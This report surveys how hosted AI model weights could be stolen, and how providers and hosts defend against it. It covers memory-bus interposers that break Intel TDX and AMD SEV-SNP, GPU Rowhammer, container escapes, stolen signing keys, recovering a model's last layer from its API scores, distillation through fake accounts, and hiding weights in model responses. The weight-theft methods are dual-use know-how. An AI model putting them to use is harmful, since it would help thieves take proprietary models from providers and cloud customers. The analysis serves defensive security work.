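In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that uses a device with $159 of parts that an attacker can install in minutes. The device makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date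 TDX system, rather than only read from it.

The researchers used DDRop to switch another customer's protected machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. They could then copy the machine's memory unencrypted and undo their changes, and its attestation would still look normal. TDX has an optional stronger mode that blocks this attack, but an attacker could still give their own machine a false measurement. A virtual machine with a back door could then pass as the approved one and request the key to the weights.

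| Attack | Disclosed | Access needed | Cost | What researchers achieved | Reply and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical | Under €50 | Read protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Intel and AMD call it out of scope |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports, passed NVIDIA's check, took a signing key from an AMD-protected machine | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
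| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access, and control of the host's software | $159 | Read protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX; interfered with AMD-protected machines | The researchers told Intel and AMD in advance; TDX's stronger mode blocks part of it |

None of these devices reads a data-centre GPU's own memory. But the server decrypts the weights in the processor's protected memory before loading them onto the GPU, so an attacker who could read that memory while the weights were there could get them without attacking the GPU.

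*Kraken* (2026) reports a proof of concept based on the electromagnetic signals that a GPU gives off while it works. Signals picked up at a distance from an RTX 4090, a gaming card, depended on a language model's weights. Recovering a trillion weights from a room full of servers would be much harder than detecting this dependence.

### Who counts as an attacker when the host owns the building

Intel and AMD don't regard the interposer attacks as flaws they have to fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". Both companies had given SecurityWeek the same answer about Battering RAM.

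AMD excluded physical attacks in its technical paper on SEV-SNP, before these attacks were demonstrated. That exclusion is reasonable for most customers. A bank that worries about hackers, for example, can assume that they won't bring a circuit board into one of Microsoft's data centres.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the hardware too. The technology is meant to protect against attacks through that company's software, but not against the company tampering with the running machine. So if Anthropic relied on it to keep Claude's weights from Google as a company, it would still have to trust Google not to tamper with the machines.

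Better hardware won't arrive soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing processors through an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this type of attack because it encrypted the same data differently with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

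The industry has instead started to check where a machine is. AMD can give a cloud company its own signing key, so that a report shows which company's machine it came from. Intel has proposed certificates in which a machine's owner vouches for it. Sakurai's own system works with processors from several chipmakers. An organisation signs a list of its processors' unique identity numbers, and a verifier accepts only the processors on that list. The check adds about five milliseconds. Apple's ledger of the Google machines in Private Cloud Compute serves a similar purpose.

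These lists would stop a thief using their own Intel server, but not the organisation that signs the lists. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access that organisation's own machines. When a provider's weights are in Google's data centre, Google is the organisation vouching that nobody has tampered with the server.

A single dishonest employee would still find the attack difficult. DDRop requires opening the server and controlling its hypervisor, and at a large cloud company different people probably have each kind of access. A host's senior management could arrange both, as could a government that ordered the host to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access among the realistic routes, along with rogue technicians and parts altered in transit.

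This removes some of the advantage that confidential GPUs have over Amazon's Nitro. Confidential GPUs still protect the weights if an intruder takes over the hypervisor, which Nitro can't do. Both now rely on the host company not to take the weights itself, although with confidential GPUs it would have to send someone into the building to do so.

### Attacks that need only the host's software

Some attacks on AMD's technology don't require physical access to the server. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack called Fabricked, which interferes with the connections inside an AMD processor as it starts up. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack worked every time, and a malicious cloud host could use it to read and change a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports.

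This attack is within SEV-SNP's scope, because SEV-SNP is meant to keep out the host's software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists firmware updates that AMD has released or plans to release for some of its Zen 5 processors. The rating reflects possible tampering with a customer's machine but no loss of secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads memory.

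In September, *Mior* (2026) described another way to misdirect traffic on the same internal network, with much the same results. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that lets the host's software recover small pieces of a protected machine's data from a cache inside an AMD processor. Even small pieces matter because a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long, and an attacker who recovered the key could decrypt a terabyte of stored weights.

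Attackers can also use side channels, which reveal a secret through its effects, such as which parts of memory a program uses. The TDXRay framework traces these patterns in Intel's protected machines. AMD reviewed that work and said in its own *TDXRay* that the techniques were known and outside its threat model. It advised programmers to write code that doesn't leak this way. HyperTheft, a 2024 side-channel attack, extracted model weights by watching encrypted memory, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

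Attestation helps only after a flaw becomes public, when a key service can refuse machines that still have the old firmware. Before Fabricked was public, whoever found it could have forged the attestation report that was supposed to expose the problem.

The connection to an attested machine can fail too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client could check a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one that processes WhatsApp messages for Meta. If the service that holds the key for the weights relied on the same kind of connection, it might send the key to a compromised machine. An internet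 standards group is working on the protocol.

### Customers who share a machine

In July 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security company, disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA software that lets containers use GPUs. A container packages a program with the files it needs. Several containers can share one operating system, so they are less strongly isolated from each other than virtual machines are. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could take full control of the computer it was running on. The attacker only had to be a customer of a service that runs customers' containers, and the exploit was three lines long.

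The flaw was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News (2025) quoted NVIDIA's warning that it could lead to "information disclosure", and SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* listed proprietary AI models among the data at risk. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025).

Customers of Claude on Bedrock couldn't have exploited this flaw, because they send text and never supply a container. It matters more for services that run customers' own software on GPUs, such as self-deployed models on Google Cloud, if those machines also hold someone else's secrets.

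*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2026) describes an attack that took a language model's weights from a shared GPU. The attack builds on Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of memory so often that bits in the next row flip. The researchers flipped bits in the tables that control which program may use which part of a GPU's memory. An ordinary program could then read everything on the GPU, including another user's model and cryptographic keys. The researchers then took over the whole computer.

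Lin and colleagues did this on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with error correction turned off. Error correction repairs most flipped bits but can slow these GPUs by up to 10% and use 6% of their memory. They found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with it off by default. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 reward, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing notice on Rowhammer.

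Error correction may not fully prevent Rowhammer attacks. In *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, Amir (2026) reported in September that an attack called GPUThor casts doubt on the advice NVIDIA had given for a year. GPUThor, too, targets workstation GPUs, whereas frontier models run on server GPUs with a different kind of memory. Nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on that memory when Lin and colleagues wrote. A host can also avoid the problem by never running a customer's program on a GPU that holds a provider's weights.

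In an older case, from November 2024, the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that someone who got a malicious model deployed in a customer's project on Google's Vertex AI could use it to copy the other tuned models there, including their adapters. The customer might download the malicious model from a public site and deploy it. The model's code ran with the permissions of a Google service account that could read far more than it needed.

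Google fixed the flaws before Palo Alto Networks published them, but neither company described the changes in much detail. The attack stayed within one customer's project and didn't reach the weights of Gemini or Claude. But it showed that an attacker can steal a company's tuned models without breaking the hypervisor or the encryption if a program has too many permissions.

### Stolen keys and false identities

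In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. It used the tokens to read email at 22 organisations, including about 60,000 messages from the US State Department.

The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a mistake in Microsoft's software let it work for business accounts too. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, with the help of detailed logs it paid extra for.

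In April 2024, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the breach on a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing this type of signing key by hand in 2021, after an outage, and had no automatic system to do it. The board also found that other large cloud companies had controls that would have limited the damage. At the time, Microsoft still didn't know how the thieves had got the key. In September 2023 it had suggested that the key leaked through a crash file, but it later acknowledged that it had found no crash file containing the key. Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into secure hardware and automated their replacement.

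In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a potentially even more damaging flaw in Entra ID, the system that manages logins for Microsoft's business customers. Microsoft's own services used undocumented tokens to act on users' behalf, and an old interface didn't check which company a token came from. Mollema could have used a token from a test account to impersonate an administrator at almost any other company. Reading a company's directory this way left no record in its logs.

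Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it within days. Exploiting it would have cost almost nothing. Microsoft gave it the highest severity rating, 10 out of 10, and said it had found no sign of abuse.

Both Microsoft cases predate the Azure-hosted version of Claude. Neither involved model weights, and nobody has shown that either would have led to them. But if Anthropic manages its rented Azure machines through Entra ID, someone posing as its administrator might be able to change who can access them. The attacker wouldn't need a circuit board, and memory encryption wouldn't stop them. A key service that also required attestation would still withhold the key from a machine running the wrong software, provided that the attacker couldn't edit the service's rules.

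### What customers can extract from the answers

In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn part of a commercial model's weights just by sending it ordinary requests. They recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

The last layer turns the model's internal result into a score for every token it might produce next. If x is the internal result, a list of h numbers, and W is the layer's matrix of weights, the scores are

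z = Wx

A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but an h of only 8,192. The 100,000 scores in z are then all mixtures of the same 8,192 numbers, so they can't vary freely. Someone who collects enough lists of scores can find h by counting the independent ways in which the scores vary. The same lists also reveal W, except for an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes its columns.

OpenAI's service didn't return full lists of scores, but it returned enough for the researchers to reconstruct them. They also found h for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the necessary scores harder or more expensive to get.

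In the example above, W has about 819 million weights, less than 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. The method doesn't extend to the layers underneath, so the weights it recovers aren't enough to run the model. It is still the clearest case of a customer obtaining secret weights from a production service, and the attackers didn't have to get past any of the host's isolation.

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers, is a bigger commercial threat. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

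The imitator gets some of Claude's abilities but none of its weights. It must start with a capable model of its own, and the result may be worse at anything the imitator's prompts didn't cover. Isolating the weights can't prevent this kind of copying. Providers and hosts can only make it harder, by checking who their customers are, limiting their use and looking for suspicious patterns across accounts. On Bedrock, AWS has to do much of this work because it sees traffic that Anthropic doesn't.

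*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers another use of fake accounts, in which a thief who has already broken into a serving machine hides the actual weights in the responses it sends to those accounts. If a service had a thousand servers, each sending out 40 kilobytes of text a second, and the thief's accounts received 1% of that traffic, a terabyte of weights would take 29 days to extract. Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size would cut that to about three days.

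### What a missing theft report can tell us

The known crimes against hosted closed models involve stolen access. In May 2024 Sysdig, a security company, described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach Claude through other companies' accounts. Sysdig calculated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen keys to generate banned images with OpenAI's models on Azure. Both groups wanted to use the models, which they could do with a customer's credentials.

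These crimes were discovered partly because someone received the bill. Copying weights costs the victim nothing at the time and leaves the original in place. The host might never notice, particularly if the thief had permission to read the file or used a method such as DDRop that restores the machine afterwards. On Bedrock, the provider would probably depend on AWS to discover and report the theft.

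A company that discovers a theft of weights may not have to tell the public. Most breach laws cover personal data, which doesn't include weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury. Publicly traded American companies must disclose security incidents that matter to investors, but the companies initially decide which ones do. When a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, the company told its staff but not the public, because no customer data had been taken. The New York Times revealed the break-in more than a year later.

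Thieves sometimes reveal a theft by publishing the model. In January 2024, an unreleased Mistral model appeared on a public website, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. An intelligence service or a rival company would have good reason to keep the theft secret and run its copy in private.
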